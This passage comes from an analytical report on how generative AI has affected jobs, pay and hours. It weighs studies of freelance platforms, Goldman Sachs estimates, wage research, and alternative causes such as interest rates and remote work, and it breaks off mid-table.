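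The 2% and 21% figures can both be right because the studies measure different things. Clients post many jobs that they never fill, so posts can fall much faster than contracts. The average number of contracts per freelancer also depends on how many freelancers are competing. If 100 freelancers share 200 contracts and both numbers fall by a fifth, the remaining freelancers still average two contracts each.

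Demirci and colleagues also found that the remaining posts were for more complex work and offered higher pay, which is consistent with Thompson's account of proofreading. Freelancers could still have earned less on average, because more people were competing for each job.

The third study, *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025), sorted posts into 116 groups of skills and had an AI model judge whether ChatGPT could replace each group. Demand for replaceable skills, including writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50% relative to its earlier trend. The drop was steepest for jobs lasting one to three weeks. Demand rose elsewhere, and work on building chatbots nearly tripled.

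All three studies find a change soon after the new tools appeared, and the two that count posts find a large one. They are good evidence that some clients stopped paying people for short pieces of writing. Their results may not carry over to salaried jobs, for several reasons:

- A freelance contract often covers a single task, while a staff writer may also interview people, attend meetings and take responsibility for mistakes.
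- Clients can move to another platform or hire freelancers directly, which looks the same in one platform's records as a client who has switched to AI.
- Freelancers on these platforms compete worldwide, so a loss of contracts is not necessarily a loss of American jobs.

The studies also cover only the first months after ChatGPT's release, when the models were far weaker than in 2026. The fall in demand for freelance writing could be larger by now, or smaller if some clients who tried AI in early 2023 went back to hiring people after seeing the results.

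### What Goldman Sachs finds by industry

In an August 19, 2026 report on AI's effect on jobs, Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs found that employment in call centres, software publishing, management consulting and advertising was well below trend across developed countries. Call-centre employment was 39% below trend in the United States, 33% in Canada and 27% in Germany, according to Webindia123's *AI hiring headwinds hit white-collar roles first, spare blue-collar labour for now* (2026).

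The 39% is how far employment was below its trend, not the share of workers who lost their jobs. If the trend was growth of 4% a year for four years, for example, employment would have fallen by about 29%. Goldman's figure also covers an industry rather than an occupation. The call-centre industry consists of firms that answer calls for other businesses, whereas customer service representatives work in nearly every industry. If a bank brings its calls in-house, or moves them from an American contractor to one in the Philippines, American call-centre employment falls even if AI plays no part.

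The August report also found that job openings had grown more slowly since late 2022 in industries more exposed to automation, especially in Germany, Australia and the United States. But it concluded that the effects were "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement*.

In an October 22 note, Goldman estimated that employment growth in the most exposed industries over the previous three months was about 10,000 jobs below its long-term trend. *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, a Chinese news report on the note by 赵 (Zhao), said that service industries that used AI more had higher unemployment, but that the link with slower job growth was not statistically significant. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) described a Goldman chart, circulated later that month, that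 also showed unemployment rising with exposure in finance, telecommunications, technical services and administration.

By December 1, Goldman described the link between AI use and weaker job growth outside manufacturing as statistically significant too. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman saw the drag in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. The result became significant within six weeks, but it may have been close to significant all along, so the change in wording is not strong evidence that the effect suddenly grew.

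The estimated effect is still small. In the mid-2026 podcast, Briggs estimated AI's combined drag on employment in technology, management consulting, graphic design and similar fields at 10,000 to 15,000 jobs a month, or 120,000 to 180,000 a year. Employment of customer service representatives alone fell by 130,180 in the year to May 2025. The periods differ, but the comparison suggests either that Goldman's estimate is too low or that AI caused only part of the fall in customer service.

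Goldman looked at 25 occupations that earlier technologies hit especially hard, including typists, proofreaders, travel agents and telephone operators. Their employment fell by 25% on average over five years, and that of photo processors by almost 60%. By comparison, full-time customer service employment fell by 8% between 2022 and 2025. In 17 of the 25 occupations, more of the decline came from an increase in workers leaving or losing their jobs than from reduced hiring, unlike in the payroll data on young workers since 2022. If AI follows the older pattern, the reduction in hiring could be an early stage, and more workers could later leave or lose their jobs.

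Goldman has also begun to track people who lose exposed jobs. Those who lost them since 2025 took about a month longer to find work than other displaced workers, and were about 10 percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later (Lichtenberg 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*). The delay was about five weeks for people aged 35 and over and three weeks for younger people. Experienced workers may be safer from AI while employed, but they seem to have more trouble finding new work if they lose their jobs.

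The industry comparisons cannot show that AI caused these losses. Computing and publishing firms are among the heaviest users of AI, and more than 60% of their workplaces use it, but technology companies were also cutting back after expanding during the pandemic.

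## Hours and pay

Employers can save on labour without employing fewer people. A firm with 20 equally paid clerks saves as much by paying each 5% less as by losing one. It can usually make such savings without cutting anyone's salary, by offering newcomers less, shrinking bonuses, shortening shifts or letting raises fall behind inflation. A salary that rises by 1% a year for three years while prices rise by 3% a year buys 5.7% less at the end.

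Studies disagree about whether AI has lowered pay in exposed occupations. Payroll records show little effect on base pay, while research on advertised and starting pay finds substantial losses. The evidence on hours is limited, but it shows no general move to shorter weeks or part-time work.

### Why average pay can mislead

Suppose a team has two juniors earning $80,000 each and two seniors earning $150,000 each, so average pay is $115,000. If one junior leaves and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises to about $126,700, though nobody got a raise. Even if the firm then cut the three remaining salaries by 5%, the average would be about $120,300, still above the original $115,000.

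Something similar seems to have happened in the CPS. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) ranks occupations by how much their exposure has grown since before ChatGPT. One standard deviation of that growth is roughly the gap between the average office-support occupation and the average computer occupation. Between the first halves of 2023 and 2026, each standard deviation was associated with a rise of about 2% in average real hourly pay. But the share of full-time workers under 30 also fell by 1.6 percentage points, and the share with a degree rose by 1.8 points.

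When Dominski and colleagues control for workers' characteristics, they find no change in pay for a given type of worker. They conclude that the 2% rise reflects a change in who works in these occupations. The workforce did change, so this is plausible, but the test is weaker than it looks because it uses a different method from the one that produced the 2%, and a similar method without those controls also shows no rise in average pay.

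Following people who stay with the same employer removes most of this problem, but it leaves out newcomers and anyone who changed jobs to earn more, so researchers also need to look at starting pay.

Base pay can mislead too, because it is only part of what some workers earn. If a developer gets $150,000 in salary and $50,000 in company shares, and the employer halves the shares, total pay falls by 12.5% while base pay stays the same.

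### Base pay in the payroll records

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use ADP payroll records of workers' annual base pay, adjusted for inflation, and find little difference in pay trends by age or exposure. Among both young and older workers who stayed with the same employer, base pay grew somewhat more slowly in more exposed jobs. Starting pay showed no obvious relationship with exposure for young workers, but it rose slightly faster in exposed jobs for older new hires.

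These differences are all small compared with the gap of roughly 20 points in young workers' employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that employers have adjusted through employment rather than base pay. This conclusion does not cover total pay, because the records exclude bonuses, overtime, commissions, shares and tips. Bonuses and shares matter most in well-paid exposed occupations, and employers there could have cut them without the cuts appearing in these data. The sample also includes only full-time workers, so it cannot show whether employers cut costs by moving people to part-time work.

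One possible reason for the stability is that employers avoid cutting salaries and may find it easier to leave a post empty. This explains the pay of existing staff better than that of new hires, since a firm can offer a new hire less without cutting anyone's salary.

After ChatGPT's release, pay for software developers aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than pay for older developers, though the difference had shrunk by mid-2026. Young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations as a whole saw no such increase. Higher demand for beginners is only one possible explanation. Average pay for young developers would also rise if firms mainly stopped hiring the lower-paid ones, as in the example of the four-person team. A shortage of young developers could also have raised their pay.

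### Evidence that pay has fallen behind

The most detailed evidence of losses comes from Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*. They study industries that rely on office work, including information, finance and professional services. Using the OEWS employer survey, they compare occupations within the same industry and adjust for how easily people can do each job from home. Between 2022 and 2025, real median hourly pay in occupations at the 90th percentile of AI exposure fell by 4.9% relative to pay in those at the 10th percentile. They detect no change in employment.

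The estimated loss was larger in 2024, at 6.7%. An effect of AI should grow as more people use it, so the smaller estimate for 2025 is slight evidence against AI as the cause, though the difference may be noise.

Azar and colleagues find larger pay losses in data from Revelio, a company that compiles online CVs and job advertisements. By the first half of 2026, starting pay had fallen by 10.8% over the same range of exposure, and advertised pay by 8.7%. These figures compare jobs within the same firm and year, so a bad year at one firm can't explain them. Controlling for new hires' sex, race, education and experience makes little difference.

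Starting pay fell by 7.5% in junior positions and 3.2% in mid-level positions, with no statistically significant change in senior ones. Among junior workers, the estimated loss was largest for those over 40, who would be counted as experienced in a comparison by age alone.

This conflicts with the payroll finding on starting pay. One possible reason is that Revelio estimates most starting salaries from advertisements, salary websites, visa applications and the CPS, using details such as job title, seniority and location. ADP records the pay employers agreed to. But errors in Revelio's estimates can't be the whole explanation, because advertised pay also fell, and it doesn't have to be estimated. The two studies also cover different industries, and a loss confined to office-based industries would be harder to see in ADP's broader sample.

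Azar and colleagues suggest why pay could fall without job losses. Workers often get a raise by moving to another employer, or by threatening to. In exposed jobs, the yearly rate of direct moves between employers fell by 2.8 percentage points relative to less exposed jobs, a drop equal to 29% of its average before ChatGPT. The rate at which people left for a long spell without work did not detectably change. If exposed workers have fewer other offers, their employers can hold back raises with less risk that the workers will leave.

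The estimated loss of pay depends heavily on the method. In the OEWS analysis, Azar and colleagues weight occupations so that the more and less exposed groups resemble each other. They estimate an average loss of 4.6% since ChatGPT's release with this weighting, and roughly 1.3% without it. In the Revelio data, giving every combination of firm, occupation and city equal weight cuts the estimate by more than half. All these versions show lower pay, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

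### Apollo's 6.7%

In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo Global Management, Edlich and Slok (2026) combine OEWS data with Anthropic's observed exposure scores for 321 occupations. They call an occupation highly exposed if its score is at least 0.5. Using a difference-in-differences design, they find that real pay in highly exposed occupations fell 6.7% relative to less exposed ones between 2015–2022 and 2023–2025. They find no significant effect on employment, and suggest that firms are benefiting from AI by holding down pay instead of cutting staff.

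Only 11 of the 321 occupations count as highly exposed, and the result depends on the exposure cutoff. The pay loss is 1.9% with a cutoff of 0.4. With a cutoff of 0.6, it is 1.7% and no longer statistically significant. Edlich and Slok take these results as a sign that pay fell more where exposure was higher, but the strictest cutoff gives the smallest loss.

Their own figures for individual occupations also fit poorly with a 6.7% loss. Between 2022 and 2024, real pay fell by an average of 0.9% in the 11 occupations and rose by 0.4% in the others, a gap of 1.3 points. Most of the 6.7% loss would therefore have to come from 2025 or from before ChatGPT's release. Some of it could predate ChatGPT because the study compares averages over several years. If relative pay in these occupations had been falling since 2018, the later average would be lower even if AI had no effect.

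The 6.7% may be the predicted difference between an occupation with an exposure score of 0 and one with a score of 1, rather than the difference between the 11 occupations and the rest. Edlich and Slok also report an estimate for blue-collar work. None of the 11 is a blue-collar occupation, so they could not have produced that estimate by simply dividing occupations into high and low exposure, but they could have produced it with the exposure score. If they also used the score for the 6.7%, the implied loss for the 11 relative to the others would be only about 3%, and no occupation would have the full 6.7% loss because none scores above 0.75.

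The paper's most dramatic estimate, a 24.3% loss for service workers, is very weak evidence. Only one of the 11 highly exposed occupations, medical transcriptionists, belongs to the service group. Customer service representatives count as office workers. If the estimate compares high-exposure and low-exposure occupations, its high-exposure group contains only medical transcriptionists. If it uses the exposure score instead, it mostly extrapolates from jobs that hardly use AI.

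The null result for employment is also weak. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 21% to a rise of about 11%, so we can't conclude from it that firms cut pay instead of jobs. Apollo's paper also doesn't independently confirm Azar and colleagues' first finding, since both use OEWS pay data.

### Other tests of pay

*Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2025) uses a British household survey of about 280,000 employees from 2017 to early 2026. The researchers had nine AI models score exposure separately to check whether the choice of model affects the result. With all nine sets of scores, pay in more exposed occupations slipped after 2022 relative to pay in less exposed ones. The slide was about 2% for occupations a quarter of the way from the top of the exposure ranking, compared with those a quarter of the way from the bottom. But it had begun before ChatGPT,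 and Henseke and colleagues do not attribute it to AI.

Meng and Chen use American employer records to study the monthly earnings of new hires who stay for at least a full quarter. Earnings of those aged 22 to 24 in exposed industries fell by about 2.7% relative to other industries and to workers aged 35 to 44. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out either no change or a loss of 6%. The people employers still hire may also differ from those they hired before.

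Two other studies add little evidence about AI's effect on pay. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, found that pay rose between 2019 and 2024 at every level of exposure, according to CFO Dive. Pay could still have risen more slowly in exposed jobs, and most of that period came before ChatGPT. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) links higher exposure to slower pay growth across the city's neighbourhoods. But the supply of workers also surged in the more exposed neighbourhoods, which could have held down pay by itself.

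Changes in the gap between high and low earners can also distort these comparisons. After the pandemic, pay rose unusually fast in low-wage American jobs, so pay in better-paid office work could have fallen relative to those jobs even without AI. However, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) reports that median pay is highest, at $75,302, in occupations with exposure between 0.4 and 0.5, and lower, at $54,510, in the most exposed ones.

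### When automation raises pay

AI can affect an occupation without lowering its pay, as Thompson's comparison of proofreaders with taxi drivers showed. In *Expertise* (2025), David Autor and Neil Thompson attribute the difference to whether the tasks left to people require more or less expertise than before.

A hypothetical bookkeeping job combines entering invoices, which most people can learn in a week, with resolving tax questions, which takes years of practice. If AI enters the invoices, only the expert work remains. The firm needs fewer bookkeepers for the same number of clients, and people who could only enter invoices no longer qualify. Employment can fall while pay rises for the remaining bookkeepers, whose skill is scarce.

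If AI resolves the tax questions instead, the remaining work is easy to learn. Many more people can then do the job, and competition among them pushes pay down. Employment can still rise, especially if bookkeeping becomes cheaper and more businesses buy it. The same share of the job may be exposed in both cases, so an exposure score doesn't distinguish them. A study that averages across occupations could find no effect on pay because gains in some offset losses in others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest this as another explanation for the small changes in base pay.

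J. Scott Davis of the Dallas Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, found no relationship between AI exposure and pay growth after 2022 across 205 occupations. He then took account of the experience premium, the extra pay that experienced workers earn over beginners in the same occupation. The median premium is 40%, but it ranges from under 10% for fast-food cooks to over 100% for lawyers and credit analysts. More exposed occupations had weaker pay growth where the premium was low, according to The Dallas Express, and modest gains where it was high.

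According to Fortune (2026), Davis argues that if AI were simply automating jobs, both pay and employment should fall. His results fit the idea that AI makes expertise more valuable in jobs that require a lot of it. But they test Autor and Thompson's argument only indirectly, because the experience premium measures how much an occupation rewards expertise, not which tasks AI has taken over.

The occupational figures in Apollo's appendix, which come from OEWS, show how varied the outcomes are.

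| Occupation, 2022 to 2024 | Change in employment | Change in real average pay |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | +7.8% | +1.3% |
| Computer programmers | −17.2% | −6.1% |
| Web developers | −11.0% | +5.1% |
| Customer service representatives | −5.3% | +2.6% |
| Data entry keyers | −14.0% | +3.2% |
| Interpreters and translators | +2.3% | −2.0% |
| Writers and authors | −11.5% | −12.7% |
| Average of the 321 occupations | +1.5% | +0.4% |

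Employment fell and pay rose for customer service representatives, data entry keyers and web developers, as one would expect if AI took over their easier tasks. Translators became slightly more numerous and worse paid, like the taxi drivers. For programmers and writers, both employment and pay fell, which looks more like a drop in demand. None of this establishes that AI was the cause. Average pay would also rise if customer service departments stopped hiring beginners. The figures also leave out freelance translators and writers.

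### Weekly hours and part-time work

There is much less evidence on hours than on pay, and the most detailed results come from one study of one household survey. Dominski and colleagues find that between the first halves of 2023 and 2026, the average working week lengthened by about 12 minutes for each standard deviation of growth in exposure. The average working week across all occupations became slightly shorter.

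The increase in average hours does not mean that individuals worked longer, because losing part-timers also raises the average, just as losing juniors raises average pay. The number of part-time workers fell by about 7% for each standard deviation, while the number of full-time workers did not detectably change. The part-time share fell by 0.7 percentage points, although it rose by about the same amount across all occupations.

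A second method follows each occupation quarter by quarter as AI improves. It shows no overall change in weekly hours from 2023 to mid-2026, although weekly hours fell by about 15 minutes in the part of that period before 2025. For workers aged 50 to 64, it shows a decline of about 22 minutes a week over the whole period, which the three-year comparison does not show. Both methods show a fall in part-time work, though it loses statistical significance in some checks.

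Any reduction in hours would probably be small and hard to detect. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), even professional workers who use generative AI report saving only about 2.8% of their working hours, or roughly an hour in a 40-hour week. Employers may also fill that time with more work instead of shortening the week. Danish research that Henseke and colleagues cite found no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours.

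Dominski and colleagues find no clear change in hours, hourly pay or the share working part-time among workers under 30, even though the number of these workers fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of AI exposure. Full-time and part-time jobs declined together, so employers do not seem to have kept young people on by cutting their hours.

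## Other explanations for the decline

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations could have fallen behind for reasons other than AI. Between 2020 and 2023, American employers moved office staff to remote work and hired heavily, then cut back on hiring as interest rates began their steepest rise in four decades. Much of this affected office jobs that also score high on AI exposure.

Researchers can separate AI from another cause only where the two would have different effects, such as a decline that starts at a different time or affects different workers. They can also compare occupations that are alike in some other respect. To control for remote work, for example, Brynjolfsson and colleagues sort occupations into five groups by how often job advertisements offered it, and in effect compare occupations more and less exposed to AI within each group. The table shows the gap in employment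 growth from November 2022 to June 2026 between workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations and those in the least exposed fifth.

| Control | Gap, firms present since 2018 (points) | Gap, firms present since 2021 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| How often advertisements offered remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
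| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote advertisements and degrees together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Only the control for degrees makes much difference. But some of the controls rely on poor measures, which makes them less effective.

### Trouble that began before ChatGPT

If AI caused the decline, the decline should have started only after employers could use AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* tests this using monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025, comparing the share of workers claiming benefits across 22 broad occupation groups. Workers in exposed groups normally claim much less often than others. This gap began to shrink in early 2022 and had disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. In the most exposed groups, claims rose before ChatGPT's release and then levelled off, whereas an effect of AI should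 have grown as more people used it.

Early 2022 was an unusually good time for office workers, so part of the rise in unemployment claims was a return to normal, and claims since then have been close to their pre-pandemic level. The records also leave out many of the graduates at the centre of the debate, because people who have never had a job usually can't claim benefits. The records are therefore better evidence on whether exposed workers lost jobs than on whether beginners failed to find them.

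Frank and colleagues therefore also examine about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 took a smaller share of new jobs in the most exposed tenth of occupations than the classes of 2013 to 2020 had at the same stage. This shortfall also began months before ChatGPT's release, and the least exposed tenth had no such shortfall. But the same graduates were also underrepresented in better-paid jobs in general, so their difficulties were not limited to occupations exposed to AI.

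Job postings began to fall at about the same time. In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Iscenko and Curto Millet used 238 million American postings and found that those for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022. Junior and senior postings in these occupations then fell roughly in parallel, and junior postings stabilised sooner. If AI were replacing beginners, junior postings should have fallen more than senior ones. Both are economists at Google, which has a commercial interest in the answer, but Frank and colleagues cite New York Fed researchers who found the same pattern using a different measure of exposure.

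A fall in hiring at every age can shrink the youngest group most, because workers leave that group when they turn 26 and fewer new hires replace them. Iscenko and Curto Millet calculate that a one-year freeze on all hiring, with no layoffs, would shrink the group aged 22 to 25 by a quarter and leave older groups the same size. They also doubt that employers could have reorganised around AI so quickly. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer-service workers had happened by June 2023, two months before OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT with the security assurances that companies wanted.

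### The end of the pandemic hiring boom

Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the young workers' relative decline began before ChatGPT. To measure how much of it came earlier, they compare the gap between the most and least exposed occupations with its 2018–2019 level. Exposed jobs did unusually well during the pandemic, and by mid-2020 their relative position had improved by about 13 points. It was back at its 2018–2019 level by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and about 17 points below that level by June 2026.

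The total fall from the peak is therefore about 30 points, of which 13 reversed the boom. If employers had only been correcting for over-hiring, the decline should have stopped in late 2022. Its continuation is a good argument against over-hiring as the main cause of the later decline, though this assumes that 2018 and 2019 were normal years and that employers did not cut too many jobs.

The timing of the fall is a weaker argument for AI, because the fall averaged about 5 points a year both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The earlier fall may have been partly a recovery in the least exposed jobs, many of which the pandemic had shut down, and a new cause may have taken over just as that recovery ended. But a single cause at work throughout would fit the same figures.

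Over-hiring was most obvious at technology companies, but the payroll gap changes little when those companies or all computer occupations are excluded. This is also evidence against another explanation, a tax change that made developers more expensive to employ. Until 2022, American companies could deduct research spending, including developers' pay, from their taxable income in the year they spent it. A change to Section 174 of the tax code then required them to spread the deduction for domestic research over five years.

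Suppose a start-up earns $1 million and spends all of it on developers. Under the old rule, it would have had no taxable profit. If it can deduct only a fifth of the pay in the first year, its taxable profit is $800,000 and it owes $168,000 at the 21% federal rate, although it has no money left. Later deductions may make up for this, but a company short of cash might hire fewer developers in the meantime.

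Frank and colleagues mention the tax change only as a hypothesis and know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on jobs. The change could have contributed to the slump in software hiring that began in 2022. However, it cannot easily explain why customer-service jobs shrank, or why employment fell for developers in their early twenties but grew for those over 30, since it applied to the pay of both age groups.

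### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, just as postings for exposed jobs peaked. Higher rates make borrowing more expensive and reduce what future profits are worth today, so companies that spend now for a return years later have the most reason to stop hiring. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider information, finance, and professional and technical services the sectors most sensitive to the cost of capital. They report that these sectors employ about 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations and less than 2% in the least exposed fifth.

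If interest rates had caused the decline, employment should have suffered most in rate-sensitive occupations, whether or not AI could do the work. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tests this using scores by Zens and colleagues for how strongly employment in each occupation responds to rates. Occupations more exposed to AI are less sensitive to rates on average. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. Young workers in the most AI-exposed jobs did worse than average in both the more and the less rate-sensitive halves of occupations.

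This is why the interest-rate control changes the payroll estimate by only a tenth of a point. However, Zens and colleagues estimated their scores from rate changes before 2020, and the scores mostly reflect industries that produce goods. They are also less detailed by occupation than the AI scores and do not distinguish between age groups. A measure that identifies builders as sensitive to interest rates may reveal little about how a software company treated its junior staff in 2022, so the control is much weaker evidence than the small change suggests.

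Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* estimates how industries respond to unexpected changes in monetary policy. On average, industries with high AI exposure are not especially sensitive to these changes. Even so, Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment by mid-2025 to those that occurred through 2023. He finds no evidence that they explain the rapid fall in hires.

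Frank and colleagues give interest rates a much larger role. In their data on unemployment claims, exposed workers lost their advantage as the federal funds rate rose. Without rates, their model shows a large effect of AI exposure after ChatGPT's release, but the effect is no longer statistically significant once the model allows exposed jobs to respond differently to rates. The result is a reason for caution about studies that leave out rates, but it can't establish that rates were the cause. All workers faced the same federal funds rate, which rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, so its effect is hard to separate from those of the many other things that changed in those years.

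The best evidence that interest rates don't explain the whole decline is that the payroll gap kept widening through June 2026, even after rates stopped rising and then fell. Hiring can take time to recover, but it is hard to argue that it would take several years. Meng and Chen tested the explanation with public data, but their measure of sensitivity to monetary policy worked too poorly to rule it in or out.

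### Degrees and the market for graduates

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations in which similar shares of workers had degrees in 2017, their payroll estimate of the gap falls from 17.9 points to 9.1 and is significant only at the 10% level. In the sample of firms present since 2021, it falls to 5.9 points and is not significant.

The original estimate may reflect a bad job market for graduates rather than an effect of AI. Many people who graduated after 2020 had spent part of their studies in pandemic closures, and employers may have found them less prepared. That would reduce the number of young accountants but not the number of young plumbers, even without ChatGPT. The share of workers with degrees would then be a confounder, meaning a factor that is correlated with AI exposure and lowers employment by itself, and the smaller estimate would be the better one.

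Alternatively, degrees may be part of how AI affects jobs. AI may replace codified knowledge most easily, and jobs that rely on such knowledge tend to require degrees. If employers hire fewer graduates because AI can replace what new graduates know, controlling for degrees removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that AI could do 80% of the tasks in every graduate occupation and 10% in every other occupation, and that young employment falls by 18% in the first group and not at all in the second. Researchers who compare graduate occupations only with each other can't tell whether AI or the graduate market caused the fall, because exposure is the same in all of them. The real data are not far from this. In every occupation in the least exposed fifth, at most 35% of workers have degrees.

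Brynjolfsson and colleagues also look separately at occupations with high and low shares of graduates. Where more than 70% of workers have degrees, employment of young workers fell overall, with little difference between more and less exposed occupations. Where fewer than 30% have degrees, it fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed, and the gap extends to workers up to age 30. A weak job market for graduates can't explain that gap. The similar declines across graduate occupations are harder to explain by AI, unless it affects most graduate jobs about equally.

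Frank and colleagues tested more directly whether AI has made textbook knowledge less valuable. They used 3 million course syllabi to estimate how closely each graduate's studies matched tasks that AI can do. Among people who started their first job after ChatGPT's release, those with a closer match had found that job slightly faster. This is only weak evidence against the idea that AI has made their training worthless, because the effect is very small, the newest syllabi date from 2017, and students who choose such courses may differ from others in ways that help them find work.

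The job market for graduates may also look worse than it is compared with the market for other young people, because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* (2026), Ozimek and Goldschlag note that unemployment has risen more among recent graduates than among young workers without degrees, which could suggest that AI is responsible. According to Meng and Chen, however, Ozimek and Goldschlag's comparison shows weaker employment among young adults both with and without degrees.

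EPI likewise finds that unemployment has risen over the past three years both for young graduates and for young workers without degrees, who are much less likely to be in exposed occupations. EPI concludes that AI is probably not driving the weakness. The rise in both groups is good evidence of a broader cause than AI or poor university schooling, which would mainly affect graduates. But it doesn't rule out an additional effect of AI on graduates, and some jobs that don't require a degree, such as customer service, are also highly exposed.

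### Remote work

Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that remote work has made junior workers less attractive to hire. Juniors need supervision, and they learn partly by watching and questioning colleagues, which is harder when everyone works from home. In their model, a firm employs a junior partly for the experienced worker that person will become. If juniors learn more slowly, the firm waits longer for that benefit, and if they need more supervision, they take up more of senior colleagues' time. One study they cite found that engineers who sat near their teammates received 18.3% more feedback on their work.

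Occupations more exposed to AI also tend to rank higher for remote work. Lambert and Schindler find a rank correlation of 0.77 across 683 occupations, with software developers and management consultants near the top of both rankings and electricians and janitors near the bottom. A study that measures only AI exposure or only remote work could easily include the other's effect in its estimate.

They therefore estimate both together, using online career records of 243 million new hires in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The table shows how much further juniors' share of hires fell after 2022 for each additional standard deviation of exposure.

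| Comparison | Exposure | Estimated alone (points) | Estimated together (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations within states | Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| Occupations within states | AI | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Occupation groups within firms | Remote work | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| Occupation groups within firms | AI | −1.59 | −0.45 |

Remote work and AI each look harmful when considered alone. When Lambert and Schindler include both, the estimate for remote work barely changes, while the estimate for AI shrinks by about 70%. Their results imply that by 2025, employers had switched from a junior to a more experienced worker in about one in 20 new hires of financial analysts, relative to carpenters.

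Some of this difference could come from how Lambert and Schindler measure remote work and AI exposure. The remote-work score records what employers offered in 2021 and 2022, while the AI score records what raters in 2023 thought a language model could do. When two related causes both matter, a regression tends to attribute more of the effect to the one measured more accurately. In their simulations, random errors in the AI score, even large ones, rarely produced their result. But the errors in a 2023 score may not be random, since AI has improved more at some tasks than at others.

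A second test, by Lambert and Schindler, does not depend on scores for whole occupations. It compared firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 with firms that had not, after matching them on exposure to both AI and remote work. The firms that had advertised such jobs later shifted further away from beginners, by about 1.0 to 1.3 points, both in whom they hired and in the experience their advertisements required. This is the strongest evidence that remote work matters, though these firms may also differ from the others in ways that affect hiring. Lambert and Schindler had no comparable measure of which firms had adopted AI.

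Brynjolfsson and colleagues got a different result from payroll data. They still found a gap of 15.2 points after adding Lambert and Schindler's own remote-work measure. Among jobs that people cannot do from home, employment of young workers grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI, such as bank tellers, receptionists and filing clerks. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of hires.

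Lambert and Schindler use online profiles, mostly from LinkedIn, and classify workers as junior based on job titles and career history, whereas the payroll study uses age. A 24-year-old with two years' experience is young in the payroll data but may not be junior in the LinkedIn data. Remote work could therefore explain why employers ask for more experience without explaining much of the fall in employment among people in their early twenties. However, Lambert and Schindler report that a study by Emanuel and colleagues attributes 64% of the rise in unemployment among young graduates since 2019 to remote work.

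Lambert and Schindler's data also complicate Iscenko and Curto Millet's finding that junior and senior postings fell together. Both pairs use job postings from Lightcast, but they measure seniority differently. Lambert and Schindler look at the years of experience employers ask for, and find that the share of postings open to people with three years or less fell further in occupations more exposed to AI or remote work. Iscenko and Curto Millet use Lightcast's label for junior jobs, which the company infers from job titles and descriptions. Employers may have kept advertising jobs with junior titles while asking for more experience.

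Remote work and AI may be connected causes of the decline. The economist David Deming suggests in *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* (Forked Lightning, 2026) that the pandemic split junior jobs into routine tasks in a form that machines can read. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that firms that took up remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If remote work did lead to greater use of AI, controlling for it would remove part of AI's effect, just as controlling for degrees might.

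Work that people can do from home may also be possible to do from abroad. Employers who moved junior work to countries such as India or Poland would have fewer young employees in the United States, even if they needed as much of that work as before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have no direct data on outsourcing, but point out that it should not affect jobs that people must do on site. Exposed jobs of that kind also declined, which suggests that outsourcing is not the whole explanation. The test is rough, since few on-site jobs are in the most exposed fifth and employers can still outsource some of them. A bank, for example, can replace a filing clerk by sending its records abroad electronically.

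### A general shortage of openings

When all employers hire less, young workers suffer first, whatever their occupation, because most older workers already have jobs. Fortune reports that Torsten Slok of Apollo blames young workers' difficulties on a labor market in which employers are hiring and firing few people.

*How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (Rodgers and Kassens, St. Louis Fed, 2026) estimates how much five conditions contributed to the worsening job market for people aged 18 to 24. Between April 2023 and December 2025, the share of this group with a job fell by 2.24 percentage points and its unemployment rate rose by 3.51 points. The paper relates individual outcomes in the CPS to differences in the five conditions between states and months. By its estimates, the decline in job openings contributed most. Growth in demand for AI skills came second,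 accounting for about 45% of the fall in employment and a third of the rise in unemployment.

For recent college graduates, the results were as follows.

| Factor | Predicted change in share employed (points) | Predicted change in unemployment rate (points) |
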